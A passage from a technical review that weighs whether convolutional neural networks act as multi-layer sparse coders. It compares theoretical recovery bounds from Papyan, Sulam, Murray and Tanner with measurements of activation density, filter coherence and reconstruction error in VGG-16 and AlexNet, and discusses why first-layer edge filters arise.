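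The proof is for signed soft thresholding, which corresponds to a two-sided ReLU. The calculation above also works for an ordinary ReLU if all the true coefficients are positive, and it covers fully connected layers because they are convolutional layers whose filters span the whole input.

The theorem guarantees that the activations lie near the particular codes that generated the signal, which is meaningful only if such codes exist. This is stronger than ordinary stability. In any network made of linear maps and ReLUs, small changes in the input cause limited changes in the activations, whether or not the signal was generated by sparse codes.

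### Layered basis pursuit

Since thresholding is the weakest of the pursuit algorithms, Papyan and colleagues propose replacing it. Their layered basis pursuit solves a full optimisation problem in each layer before going on to the next:

minimise ½‖Γ̂ᵢ₋₁ − DᵢΓ‖² + ξᵢ‖Γ‖₁,

where Γ̂₀ is the input signal and ξᵢ sets the price of large coefficients. ISTA can solve each problem, and a single iteration per layer gives back the forward pass with signed thresholding. Fifty iterations in each of ten layers would make a network of 500 layers in which every group of 50 uses the same dictionary. Deconvolutional networks, which other researchers introduced in 2010, already had this structure but no guarantees.

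Without noise, layered basis pursuit recovers all the codes exactly whenever the uniqueness condition holds. With noise, the condition tightens to

‖Γᵢ‖₀,∞ < ⅓(1 + 1/μ(Dᵢ)),

which no longer involves the ratio of smallest to largest coefficient. At a coherence of 0.01 this allows 33 non-zeros per stripe, whereas the forward pass is limited to five if the smallest coefficient is a tenth of the largest. The algorithm then never activates a wrong atom, though it may miss some small coefficients.

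The weak point is the size of the error. For one layer, each coefficient can be wrong by up to 7.5 times the noise in the worst patch. A patch of the code with p non-zeros can therefore have an error of √p times that, and this becomes the noise for the next layer. After K layers the bound is

7.5ᴷ · √p₁ · √p₂ · … · √p_K

times the original noise. For three layers with nine non-zeros per patch, this is 7.5³ × 3³ = 421.9 × 27, or about 11,400.

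In an image with brightness values from 0 to 1, stored in 256 grey levels, rounding alone changes each pixel by up to 0.002, so the change to a 3 × 3 patch has a Euclidean length of up to 0.006. Multiplied by 11,400, this allows an error of about 67 in the third layer, although a completely white patch has a length of only 3. For ten layers the factor would be about 3 × 10¹³. These are upper limits, and actual errors may be far smaller, but we can't learn anything about the deep layers of a real network from limits this large.

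The error bound for the forward pass also grows with depth. The threshold in each layer has to exceed the noise, so the noise term in the bound at least doubles and is then multiplied by √p. With nine non-zeros per patch (p = 9), the noise term grows by a factor of at least 6 per layer and 216 over three layers. The bound also includes errors that remain without any noise.

### A test on constructed signals

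Papyan and colleagues tested the theorems on artificial one-dimensional signals with known codes. Each layer had a single filter and a stride of 6. The first layer's filter was a standard wavelet of length 29. The deeper layers used a filter of length 20 with seven non-zero entries, all whole numbers between −8 and 8 before scaling. They drew such filters at random and kept one with low coherence. Whole numbers keep the coefficients from becoming very small, because overlapping entries either cancel completely or leave a sizeable value. The coherence was 2.44 × 10⁻⁴ in the first layer and 4.33 × 10⁻³ in the others.

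The three-layer test started with a code Γ₃ of length 100, in which between 20 and 66 positions were set to +1 or −1. Multiplying Γ₃ by the dictionaries in turn gave codes of length 600 and 3,600, then a signal of 21,600 samples. The task was to recover the codes from the signal.

| Test | Layered thresholding | Layered basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, no noise | All supports correct, coefficients inexact | All codes exact |
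| Two layers, weak noise | All supports correct | All supports correct |
| Five layers, very weak noise | Supports wrong | All supports correct |

In the three-layer test, soft thresholding was least accurate in the deepest layer, as the theory predicts. Hard thresholding was more accurate, and its errors in the second and third layers were about equal. Using the best possible thresholds for each signal, instead of the theorem's, slowed the loss of accuracy in soft thresholding but did not stop it. Papyan and colleagues note that a network learns its biases and might reduce the loss of accuracy in the same way.

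In the two-layer test, the noise was roughly 1/2,700 the size of the signal. With the theorem's settings, layered basis pursuit did no better than soft thresholding and worse than hard thresholding. With hand-picked settings, it clearly outperformed both in the second layer. The five-layer test needed much weaker noise, about 1/1,700,000 of the signal, because the errors grow with depth. Thresholding failed in that test because multiplying by four integer filters in a row had spread the coefficients in the first code over a wide range of sizes. Papyan and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation helps real networks with such uneven coefficients, but they leave the question open.

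These signals are about as favourable to the theory as possible. In the three-layer test, the first dictionary has 3,600 atoms for 21,600 samples, one sixth as many atoms as dimensions. Each atom overlaps only very slightly with at most eight others, so the atoms are linearly independent and each signal has only one code, sparse or not. With a stride of 6, a first-layer stripe has nine coefficients, and in some codes up to eight of them were non-zero. The dictionaries are also nearly orthogonal, so a single thresholding step is almost exact apart from the shrinkage.

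The experiment confirms that the proofs and the code agree. It does not test a trained network, natural images or a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. Whether the theorems apply to real networks depends on measurable properties of those networks, especially the coherence of their filters and the density of their activations.

### Whether any signals fit every layer

A more basic worry is that the model may describe no signals except zero. Sulam and colleagues show that this happens if the dictionaries are random. If every entry of D₂ comes from a normal distribution, any combination of a few of its atoms is non-zero nearly everywhere. A sparse Γ₂ then produces a dense Γ₁, so no non-zero signal has sparse codes in both layers.

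A remedy is to make the filters themselves sparse. If each second-layer filter has at most s non-zero weights, each non-zero in Γ₂ creates at most s non-zeros in Γ₁. Sulam and colleagues turn this into a sufficient condition:

s ≤ λ₁/(cλ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the limits on the local counts in the two layers and c is about 2 for one-dimensional signals with filters of equal length. If the first code may have 20 non-zeros per stripe and the second five, a second-layer filter may have only two non-zero weights. A filter of length 3 that spans 64 channels has 192.

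A model that breaks this rule can still contain signals if contributions from different atoms cancel, but that requires the coefficients to match precisely. Sulam and colleagues also cite evidence that setting many of a trained network's weights to zero doesn't reduce its accuracy much. This makes sparse filters more plausible than they first appear, although it doesn't show that the remaining weights are few enough. When they trained the model's dictionaries on handwritten digits, with a penalty on non-zero weights, about 99 per cent of the weights in the deeper layers became zero.

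Papyan and colleagues define a looser version of the model in which each code only has to be close to the next layer's reconstruction of it. Real signals can fit this version more easily, but the codes no longer agree with one another. The forward pass and layered basis pursuit also produce inconsistent codes on noisy signals. D₁Γ̂₁ and D₁D₂Γ̂₂ are then different signals, and neither has to satisfy the model.

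Sulam and colleagues instead look for the nearest signal that satisfies the model exactly. Their algorithm first finds the deepest code, using the product of all the dictionaries, and then computes the other codes by multiplication: Γ̂₂ = D₃Γ̂₃, then Γ̂₁ = D₂Γ̂₂. If the problem is solved exactly, the squared error at every layer is at most 4/(1 − (2k − 1)μ) times the squared noise, where μ is now the coherence of the product dictionary for that layer. The errors no longer multiply from layer to layer, so if (2k − 1)μ is 0.5 throughout, the bound is 8 times the squared noise in all three layers, compared with 8, 64 and 512 times for the looser problem.

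One experiment compared the two approaches on artificial signals of length 200, with added noise and dictionaries of 250, 300 and 350 atoms. This is a harder test than the one with wavelets, since every dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. Working from the deepest code recovered the codes more accurately than working layer by layer, even though the layer-by-layer method used a stronger pursuit than thresholding and was given the correct number of non-zeros. Its errors in the first layer made its estimates for all the later layers worse.

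This answers the objection for the model but not for convolutional networks, which work layer by layer. The better guarantee applies to a different architecture. As Sulam and colleagues point out, if the new algorithm finds the deepest code with one thresholding step, the result is a network with a single ReLU at the very end.

### Typical cases instead of worst cases

All the bounds so far assume the worst case, where the overlaps between atoms add up in the most harmful way. Murray and Tanner (2018), in *Towards an understanding of CNNs*, study a typical case by multiplying each atom by a random sign, +1 or −1. The contributions of k overlapping atoms then partly cancel, and their sum is usually around μ√k instead of μk, so the number of non-zeros that thresholding can handle grows with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ.

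Without noise, their condition for finding the right support in one layer, with a probability of failure of at most δ, is

k ≤ (|Γmin|/|Γmax|)² / (8 ln(2M/δ)) · 1/μ²,

where M is the length of the code. The constant in front is small. The table compares this limit with the worst-case one for a code of length 100,000, a failure probability of 1 per cent and coefficients of equal size.

| Coherence | Worst-case limit per stripe | Typical-case limit per stripe |
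|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 74 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 7,435 |

The typical-case result improves on the older bound only for coherences below about 0.015. Murray and Tanner note that image filters usually have no more than 7 × 7 pixels, with about twice as many filters as pixels. A dictionary of that shape has a coherence of at least 0.10, even without the shifted copies. Filters in deeper layers span many channels, so their coherence can be lower. The typical-case result also depends on the square of the ratio of coefficients, so uneven coefficients weaken it more than they weaken the worst-case bound.

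The random signs are another limitation. Murray and Tanner call them mainly a device for the proof, though they see a loose resemblance to dropout, a training method that switches off random units. A trained network has fixed filters, and its activations after a ReLU are never negative, so nothing ensures that overlaps cancel as they do with random signs. Their version of thresholding also requires the correct number of non-zeros in advance, while a network has only its biases.

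In *Deep CNN Sparse Coding Analysis*, Murray and Tanner don't test a trained network either, but their analysis leads them to predict that if sparse coding helps explain why convolutional networks succeed, then training these networks to have less coherent filters would improve their performance.

### Whether networks can compute the codes

The forward pass gives only approximate codes, so one may ask whether any convolutional network can do better. Li and colleagues prove that some can. If a signal has codes that meet the uniqueness condition at every layer, there is a convolutional network with ReLUs whose outputs differ from the true codes by at most

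C·e^(−cK),

where C and c depend on the dictionaries and on the size and sparsity of the codes, and the depth of the network is proportional to K. The error falls exponentially with depth, so each further correct digit costs a fixed number of extra layers. Errors in the signal or between the layers of the model add a term proportional to their sum.

The construction builds on the LISTA variant with coupled matrices. Li and colleagues unroll its iterations for each dictionary in turn and replace each matrix multiplication with a stack of small convolutions. They extend the result to other activation functions and to transformers.

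This removes one possible objection, that convolutional networks might be unable to represent the codes. It gives less support to the claim that a trained network's layers are dictionaries. In the construction, a single dictionary takes up many network layers, and the filters in those layers are not its atoms. The networks can also be very large. For one dictionary with 784 pixels and 25,088 atoms, the number of weights in the theorem grows as K times (784 + 25,088)², or about 670 million per unit of K before constant factors. An ordinary convolutional layer with thirty-two 3 × 3 filters has 288 weights. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and its proof gives no reason to think that training on labelled images finds them.

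## What measurements of trained networks show

The guarantees for the multi-layer model depend on how similar a network's filters are and how many of its units are active. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured both in two trained networks and tested whether a layer's filters can rebuild the layer's input. They wanted to explain why people can recover an image fairly well from a network's activations, but their results also directly test the dictionary view.

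Papyan and colleagues tested their theorems only on constructed signals, though they are sometimes credited with evidence from trained networks. Tarhan and Akar (2018), for example, write in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Inverse Problem Theory and Sparse Representations* that Papyan and colleagues proved, by inspecting the activations of a trained network, that layers become sparse dictionaries.

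VGG-16, the larger of the two networks, has thirteen convolutional layers in five groups, with max pooling after each group. All its filters cover 3 × 3 positions. "Conv 5,2" is the second layer of the fifth group. AlexNet is older and has five convolutional layers. Both networks learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

### How many units are active

The second column of the table gives the activation density that Gilbert and colleagues measured in VGG-16 on ImageNet's validation photographs. Multiplying this density by the number of channels gives the average number of active units at each position. The last column compares that average with the number of values the layer receives there.

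| Layer | Density (%) | Active units per position | Input values per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv 1,1 | 49.1 | 31 | 3 |
| conv 1,2 | 69.7 | 45 | 64 |
| conv 2,1 | 67.4 | 86 | 64 |
| conv 2,2 | 49.7 | 64 | 128 |
| conv 3,1 | 53.4 | 137 | 128 |
| conv 3,2 | 51.9 | 133 | 256 |
| conv 3,3 | 28.7 | 73 | 256 |
| conv 4,1 | 35.6 | 182 | 256 |
| conv 4,2 | 29.6 | 152 | 512 |
| conv 4,3 | 12.6 | 65 | 512 |
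| conv 5,1 | 23.9 | 122 | 512 |
| conv 5,2 | 20.6 | 105 | 512 |
| conv 5,3 | 7.3 | 37 | 512 |

Without any learning, one would expect about 50 per cent of the units in a layer to be active. The first six layers are no sparser than that, and two of them are clearly denser. From conv 3,3 onwards the activations are sparser than this baseline, and in the last layer only one unit in fourteen is active.

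Conv 1,1, conv 2,1 and conv 3,1 have more active units than input values. The first layer, for example, represents the three colour values of each pixel with 31 non-zero numbers. The activations of these three layers therefore can't be the sparsest codes of their inputs, whatever the filters are. If a code uses more atoms than the signal has values, those atoms are linearly dependent, so one can shift weight among them, without changing the signal, until one atom's weight reaches zero. One can repeat this until no more atoms remain than values.

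The deep layers pass this test easily, though they don't always make their input much sparser. Conv 5,2 only reduces the number of non-zeros per position from about 122 to about 105, while Conv 5,3 reduces it from 105 to 37.

The last layer is no sparser than the first when measured by the number of non-zeros per stripe, which is the measure used in the theorems. A stripe for 3 × 3 filters covers 25 positions, so it holds about 790 non-zeros in conv 1,1, 4,600 in conv 4,1 and 930 in conv 5,3. Papyan and colleagues expected this number to fall with depth, because deeper filters are more abstract and fewer of them should be enough to describe an image. The percentage of non-zeros does roughly fall with depth, but deeper layers also have more channels.

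Pooling raises the density, because a pooled value is non-zero if any value in its block is. The density rises from 69.7 to 80.8 per cent after the first group and from 7.3 to 13.1 per cent after the last. If the units of conv 5,3 were active independently of one another, pooling over 2 × 2 blocks would have raised its density to 26 per cent. The actual increase is smaller because active units cluster. Blocks with any activity have an average of 2.2 active positions out of four. If the filter is smooth, a full pursuit would tend to represent such a cluster of shifted copies of the filter with fewer atoms.

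The densities of AlexNet's five layers are, in order, 49.4, 19.0, 31.1, 31.0 and 9.8 per cent. The first layer is again at the baseline, and the last is the sparsest. Pooling raises the densities of the first, second and fifth layers to 87.8, 44.1 and 28.2 per cent.

*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) measures activation sparsity by counting exact zeros after the ReLU, as Gilbert and colleagues do, for single channels as well as whole layers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares the activations of units in ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, with the units' contributions to the output. The contributions are more consistently sparse. In a second network in the same study, sparsity first falls with depth and then rises, roughly as it does in VGG-16.

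These counts depend heavily on the activation function. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes the continued dominance of ReLU in convolutional networks largely to the zeros it produces. GELU produces almost no exact zeros, so anyone who wants sparse activations has to impose them. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) does this in a ResNet-18 by keeping only the largest 1 to 20 per cent of the GELU outputs. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits a separate dictionary to the activations of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. This tests a different claim from the one that a layer's own filters act as a dictionary.

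### How similar the filters are

To see what training does to coherence, Gilbert and colleagues compared VGG-16's learned filters with random filters of the same sizes.

| Layer | Coherence, learned filters | Coherence, random filters |
|---|---|---|
| conv 1,1 | 0.943 | 0.670 |
| conv 1,2 | 0.734 | 0.122 |
| conv 2,1 | 0.644 | 0.155 |
| conv 2,2 | 0.747 | 0.105 |
| conv 3,1 | 0.584 | 0.110 |
| conv 3,2 | 0.484 | 0.090 |
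| conv 3,3 | 0.519 | 0.080 |
| conv 4,1 | 0.460 | 0.092 |
| conv 4,2 | 0.457 | 0.062 |
| conv 4,3 | 0.404 | 0.062 |
| conv 5,1 | 0.410 | 0.070 |
| conv 5,2 | 0.410 | 0.067 |
| conv 5,3 | 0.405 | 0.067 |

The first layer is a special case because its 64 filters have only 27 weights each, so even random ones include a fairly similar pair. In all the other layers, the learned filters are four to seven times as coherent as the random ones. AlexNet's learned filters are also more coherent than random ones, with 0.917 against 0.200 in the first layer and 0.339 against 0.103 in the last. Training usually starts from random filters, so on this measure it moves networks away from what the theorems require.

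The coherence of the whole dictionary could be higher still. *Working Locally Thinking Globally* (2016) proves that a convolutional dictionary's coherence is at least as high as that of the filters it is made from, because the dictionary also contains the filters' shifted copies.

These coherence values may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, coherence depends on a single pair of filters, and most of the about 131,000 pairs in conv 5,2 could be nearly orthogonal. The slides *Convolutional Neural Networks in View of Sparse Coding* cite Shang's 2015 measurements of *average* coherence in the layers of an "all-conv" network. An average describes a typical layer better, but the theorems need the maximum. Second, some of the highest values may come from pairs of a filter and its near negative, which are harmless for sparse coding. Gilbert and colleagues note that trained filters often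 come in such pairs, and did not remove them.

### Comparing the measurements with the theorems

For conv 5,2, the coherence of 0.41 gives a uniqueness bound of

½(1 + 1/0.41) = 1.7,

so each stripe may contain one non-zero. A stripe in this layer has 5 × 5 × 512 = 12,800 coefficients. With 20.6 per cent of them active, it contains about 2,600 non-zeros on average.

The bound doesn't allow more than one non-zero in any other layer either. The lowest coherence in either network is 0.339, in AlexNet's last layer, which gives a bound of 1.97. The coherence would have to be below 0.0002 for the bound to allow 2,600 non-zeros. Even random filters, with a coherence of 0.067, allow only seven.

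The typical-case analysis by Murray and Tanner doesn't help here, because its condition allows only 0.04 non-zeros per stripe in Conv 5,2, which means none. This figure assumes about 100,000 units, a failure probability of 1 per cent and coefficients of equal size.

If photographs met the conditions of the theorem about the forward pass and VGG-16 had suitable biases, the active units would be exactly the support of the true code, and no stripe would have more than one active unit. Stripes actually have hundreds or thousands. So either photographs don't meet the conditions or the biases are unsuitable, and in both cases the theorem doesn't explain what VGG-16 does.

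The dictionary claim could still be true even though the guarantee fails, because the bounds are sufficient but not necessary. The layer conv 5,2 shows how loose they are. It has as many atoms as input values, and if those atoms are linearly independent, every possible input has exactly one code, whether sparse or dense. Gilbert and colleagues suggest replacing exact sparsity with the weaker requirement that a few coefficients are large and the rest small. They conclude that the hidden units have "a much richer structure than mathematical analysis suggests".

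### Max pooling as hard thresholding

Since the coherence theorems don't apply, one needs either a different theory or a direct test, and Gilbert and colleagues provide both. Their theory uses iterative hard thresholding, a relative of ISTA with the update

γᵗ⁺¹ = H(γᵗ + Wᵀ(x − Wγᵗ)).

The function H leaves some coefficients unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Starting from γ⁰ = 0, the first iteration gives H(Wᵀx).

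In their version, H divides the coefficients of each filter into blocks and keeps only the largest in each block. A layer with max pooling does the same, except that it also discards the zeros, which makes the map smaller. Pooling, which Papyan and colleagues had to leave out, now produces the sparsity, and the bias no longer has a role.

The corresponding assumption is that the input has a code with at most one non-zero entry per block. In the proofs, a block contains all the positions of a filter, so each filter may appear at most once in the whole signal. This is unrealistic for photographs, where the same edge or texture occurs in many places. The experiments on VGG-16 used 2 × 2 blocks instead.

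In place of coherence, the theory relies on the restricted isometry property, which requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of sparse vectors. For every allowed code γ,

(1 − δ)‖γ‖² ≤ ‖Wγ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖γ‖².

If the atoms are orthogonal, δ is zero. The smaller δ is, the more the dictionary behaves like an orthogonal one for sparse codes.

Gilbert and colleagues prove that random Gaussian filters have this property with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

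Mℓ²/D ≥ (C/δ²) · (k(log K + log n) − log ε),

where M is the number of input channels, ℓ the filter length, D the signal length, K the number of filters, n the number of positions, k the number of non-zeros and C a constant. Long filters and many channels make the property easier to satisfy, while more non-zeros make it harder.

A second theorem bounds the error when a layer computes a code in one step and the same filters turn it back into a signal. If δ is the constant for single codes and δ′ the constant for sums of two such codes, the error relative to the length of the input is at most

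(5δ′/(1 − δ)) · √((1 + δ′)/(1 − δ′)).

When both constants are 0.05, the error bound is 0.28. It passes 1 when they reach about 0.15, and beyond that the theorem is useless, because guessing zero everywhere gives an error of exactly 1.

### Do the learned filters preserve length?

To estimate δ for conv 5,2, Gilbert and colleagues generated 1,000 random codes about as sparse as VGG-16's real activations and computed the ratio ‖Wγ‖/‖γ‖ for each. The ratios clustered around 1, with a slightly wider spread than for random filters.

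The centre of that distribution is weak evidence because the codes had random signs. The overlaps between atoms therefore cancel on average, and the expected squared length of Wγ equals that of γ for *any* dictionary of unit-length atoms, so only the narrow spread depends on the filters.

A second, more realistic experiment took the actual activations of conv 5,1, which are the input to conv 5,2, and used an optimisation algorithm to find sparse codes that rebuild them from conv 5,2's filters. The ratios were again within about 0.05 of 1, and the paper concludes that the isometry property holds despite the high coherence. However, the network never computes these codes itself, and a ratio near 1 doesn't show how sparse they are or how closely they rebuild the input.

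The theorem needs the inequality to hold for every allowed code, and these samples cover only some of them. A code that uses only the two most similar filters in conv 5,2, with weights of 1 and −1 (or 1 and 1 if their inner product is negative), has a squared length of 2. The resulting signal has a squared length of 2 − 2 × 0.41 = 1.18. The ratio is 0.59, so δ is at least 0.41, assuming the blocks allow this pair to be active together. For that value, the theorem permits an error of more than five times the length of the input. The random samples look much better because they almost never consist of just the worst pair.

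### Can a layer's filters rebuild its input?

Gilbert and colleagues tested this directly on VGG-16, without relying on a theorem. They took the activations after each of the first four pooling steps and multiplied them by the next layer's filters. They kept the largest responses, matching the sparsity of the real network, and used the same filters to turn those responses back into a vector. Then they scaled this vector to the length of the original and measured the relative error.

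They ran the same procedure with random filters. They also replaced the reconstruction with random numbers as another baseline. This gives an error of 1.414 in every layer because two unrelated vectors of equal length are at right angles on average.

Because the vectors match in length, a relative error of e corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − e²/2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Applying this formula to the average errors gives approximate cosines.

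| Activations | Error, learned filters | Error, random filters | Cosine, learned | Cosine, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pooling 1 | 0.895 | 0.872 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| After pooling 2 | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| After pooling 3 | 0.912 | 0.862 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| After pooling 4 | 1.051 | 0.992 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The reconstructions point in roughly the right direction but are poor. With learned filters and the best possible scaling, they account for 36 per cent of the input's squared length (the square of the cosine) after the first pooling step and 20 per cent after the fourth. Gilbert and colleagues found errors of only 0.1 to 0.2 on artificial one-dimensional signals that were sparse combinations of random filters.

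The random-number baseline also makes the results look better than they are. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so even a vector with the same positive value everywhere has a positive cosine with them. If the non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution, the measured densities imply that this constant vector would have cosines of roughly 0.64, 0.59, 0.48 and 0.34 after the four pooling steps. Its cosines would be higher than those of the learned filters after the first two steps and lower after the last two.

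Some of the error comes from the procedure itself. Pooling discards the position of each maximum, and Gilbert and colleagues put every value back in the top-left corner of its block, which will often be the wrong place. They also ran only one iteration. A full pursuit with the correct positions would do better, so good sparse codes over these filters may still exist. But the test does show that one step of the kind a layer performs doesn't come close to such a code.

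They also fed the rebuilt activations into a separate network trained to turn activations into images. The image errors were lower, between 0.33 and 0.69 with learned filters. But this decoder also receives the positions of the maxima, so it can produce a rough outline of the photograph even from random activations. After the fourth pooling step, the image error was 0.379 with learned filters and 0.436 with random activations, so most of the image quality there came from the decoder.

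### What the random filters imply

Random filters gave a smaller reconstruction error than learned ones in all four comparisons of activations and in three of the four comparisons of images. This was good news for Gilbert and colleagues, whose theory is about random filters and who wanted to know why trained networks come close to it. But it is a problem for the claim that training turns filters into a dictionary, because if VGG-16 had learned atoms suited to its own activations, its filters should reconstruct those activations better than random ones do.

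Random filters do well because most of the errors cancel when one measures a vector along many random directions and then adds those directions together, weighted by the measurements. If there are r times as many filters as input channels and nothing is set to zero, random matrix theory gives a cosine of about √(r/(1 + r)) between the result and the original. In VGG-16, r is 2 for the first three pooling steps and 1 for the fourth, so the cosines would be 0.82 and 0.71. The measured values for random filters are lower, as expected after pooling, and they too are lowest after the fourth step. Almost any large set of filters can therefore achieve a cosine of around 0.5.

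The comparison puts the learned filters at somewhat of a disadvantage. They overlap more, and a single step can't correct for overlaps between atoms, so stopping early increases their error more. A full pursuit might reverse the order. Testing this would require running the same solver with both sets of filters and comparing the errors at equal sparsity.

Gilbert and colleagues also compared random and learned filters on image classification, a task that networks are trained for. They built networks with one, two and three convolutional layers and tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one version they left the filters random and trained only the final classifier.

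| Convolutional layers | Accuracy, random filters | Accuracy, learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% |

Learning the filters hardly reduces classification errors in a one-layer network, but it removes more than half of them in a three-layer network. By contrast, in the reconstruction test, VGG-16's trained filters were slightly worse than random ones at rebuilding their input, though VGG-16 is a much larger network than these.

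## Why trained networks have edge filters and few active units

The measurements on VGG-16 count against the claim that its filters are a dictionary for its own activations. Supporters of the claim usually point out that the first layer's filters look like the atoms that sparse coding learns from photographs, and that many of a trained network's activations are zero. Both observations are correct, but dictionary learning may not be needed to explain them.

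### Edge filters from sparse coding

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary from small patches of natural images. They minimised the usual sparse coding objective, reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, over both the dictionary and the codes (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026, *Binary Sparse Codes*). Learning alternates between finding codes for the patches with the dictionary fixed and adjusting the dictionary with the codes fixed. The objective has no term for edges, yet the atoms became short striped patterns, each with its own orientation, position and stripe width. Such patterns, called Gabor filters, resemble the stimuli that cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to.

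In 1994, Field gave a reason to expect edge filters and few active units. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, but a code can remove all correlations between pairs of pixels without representing edges, because an edge is a coordinated arrangement of many pixels. Field argued that to exploit such structure, a code needs units that are inactive for most inputs and respond strongly to the few that contain a particular pattern.

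AlexNet's first-layer filters look much like Olshausen and Field's. The slides for Papyan's 2017 Stanford lecture, *Convolutional Neural Networks in View of Sparse Coding*, show the two sets together under the heading "Evidence", labeling Olshausen and Field's "explicit sparsity" and AlexNet's "implicit sparsity". The implied argument is that AlexNet learns the same filters without a sparsity penalty because something in its training has the same effect.

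This comparison is possible only in a convolutional network's first layer. A first-layer filter spans three colour channels and can be displayed as a small picture, but a filter in the next layer may span 64. The multi-layer sparse model avoids this problem, because multiplying the dictionaries turns every deep atom into a pattern of pixels. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2018), in *From biological vision to unsupervised hierarchical sparse coding*, trained a two-layer version of the model on 400 photographs of faces. The eight first-layer atoms became edge filters, and the second-layer atoms, displayed using the product of both dictionaries, were combinations of edges that matched particular regions of a face. A convolutional network has a ReLU between its layers, so no fixed product of filters describes what a deep unit responds to. Even first layers can be uninformative, since VGG-16's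 3 × 3 filters are too small to show a striped pattern.

### Other ways to get edge filters

Independent component analysis (ICA) produces similar filters from a different objective. It first whitens the patches, rescaling them so that they have the same variance in every direction. It then looks for directions w in which the projections w·x of the whitened patches x are least like a normal distribution. One measure of non-normality is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when most values are close to zero and a few are extreme.

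Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, ran ICA on 100,000 patches from ImageNet and obtained filters much like AlexNet's. Principal component analysis, which finds directions of high variance, gave waves that span the whole patch. They also tracked three convolutional networks during training. The excess kurtosis of the first-layer projections started near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, just as AlexNet's filters became striped. This doesn't establish that non-normality drives the learning. Edge filters respond strongly to few patches, so the two changes may be one event measured in two ways.

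ICA is closely related to sparse coding because it looks for projections with high kurtosis, which are mostly near zero. But these projections are measurements of the signal, so ICA is an analysis method rather than a synthesis method. Its objective has no reconstruction term, and it doesn't need more atoms than pixels. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the units at its two ends are active together. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (Brito and Gerstner, 2016) shows that a nonlinear form of this rule underlies sparse coding, ICA and several models of how the brain's visual cells develop. On natural images, the filter shapes depended strongly on the images and their preprocessing, and only modestly on the choice of nonlinearity. Localised filters required neither an overcomplete dictionary nor sparse activity.

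*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) is the most direct test of what shapes the first layer of convolutional networks. It measured how strongly a layer's filters respond, on average, to each principal component of the image patches, which gives a profile of the layer's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail. Trained networks were most sensitive to intermediate detail. The profiles of VGG-11 networks trained from different random starts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other, but close to zero with the untrained profile.

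This profile also appeared in networks trained on random labels, which suggests that it is not an adaptation to recognising objects. The profiles of networks trained on true and random labels had correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA, a set of faces. Learned first-layer filters were hardly necessary for deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10, which performed about as well when the first layer was random and frozen.

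Chowers and Weiss explain the profile with a formula for a simple network that has one convolutional layer and no ReLU. If λ² is the variance of the patches along a component, η the step size and t the number of training steps, the sensitivity to that component is proportional to

|1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ| / λ.

Photographs vary most in their coarse components, so λ is large for coarse components and small for fine ones. With η = 0.5, the formula gives these values for three components.

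| Steps | Coarse (λ = 1) | Intermediate (λ = 0.3) | Fine (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |

Training starts with the coarse components and ends with whitening, where sensitivity is proportional to 1/λ. If it stops in between, the network is most sensitive to the intermediate components. The labels don't appear in the formula because it assumes they are uncorrelated with any single component, which is nearly true of real datasets. When the number of steps was fitted, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the profiles of real networks. When Chowers and Weiss created labels that depended on one component, the profiles for true and random labels no longer matched.

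The formula explains how much coarse and fine detail the filters pick up, but not why they look like edges. The profile stays the same under any rotation of the set of filters, so sets that look nothing alike can share it. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) illustrates this with 70 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The main directions of variation among the filters match those among the image patches, though this is hard to see in individual filters. Explaining localised edges still requires the structure beyond pairwise correlations that sparse coding and ICA both exploit. The resemblance to Olshausen and Field's atoms is therefore good evidence that the statistics of photographs shape the first layer, but weak evidence that the layer is a dictionary for rebuilding them.

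### How training switches units off

The two observations also come from different layers. AlexNet's first layer has the edge filters, but its activations are no sparser than an untrained layer's. Few units are active in the late layers, whose filters nobody can compare with Olshausen and Field's atoms.

Raising a layer's thresholds is enough to make it sparse. With batch normalisation, if the values entering the ReLU are roughly normal, the share of a channel's units that are active depends only on the ratio of its learned shift h to its learned scale g. The share is 50 per cent when h is zero, 16 per cent when h/g is −1 and 7 per cent when h/g is −1.5. Anything in training that makes h more negative will therefore produce more zeros, whatever the filter represents.

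Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, identify one such pressure. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has activations aᵢ with outgoing weights vᵢ, so that its output is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and the target is y. For squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to an active unit aⱼ is

aⱼ‖vⱼ‖² + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vⱼ·y,

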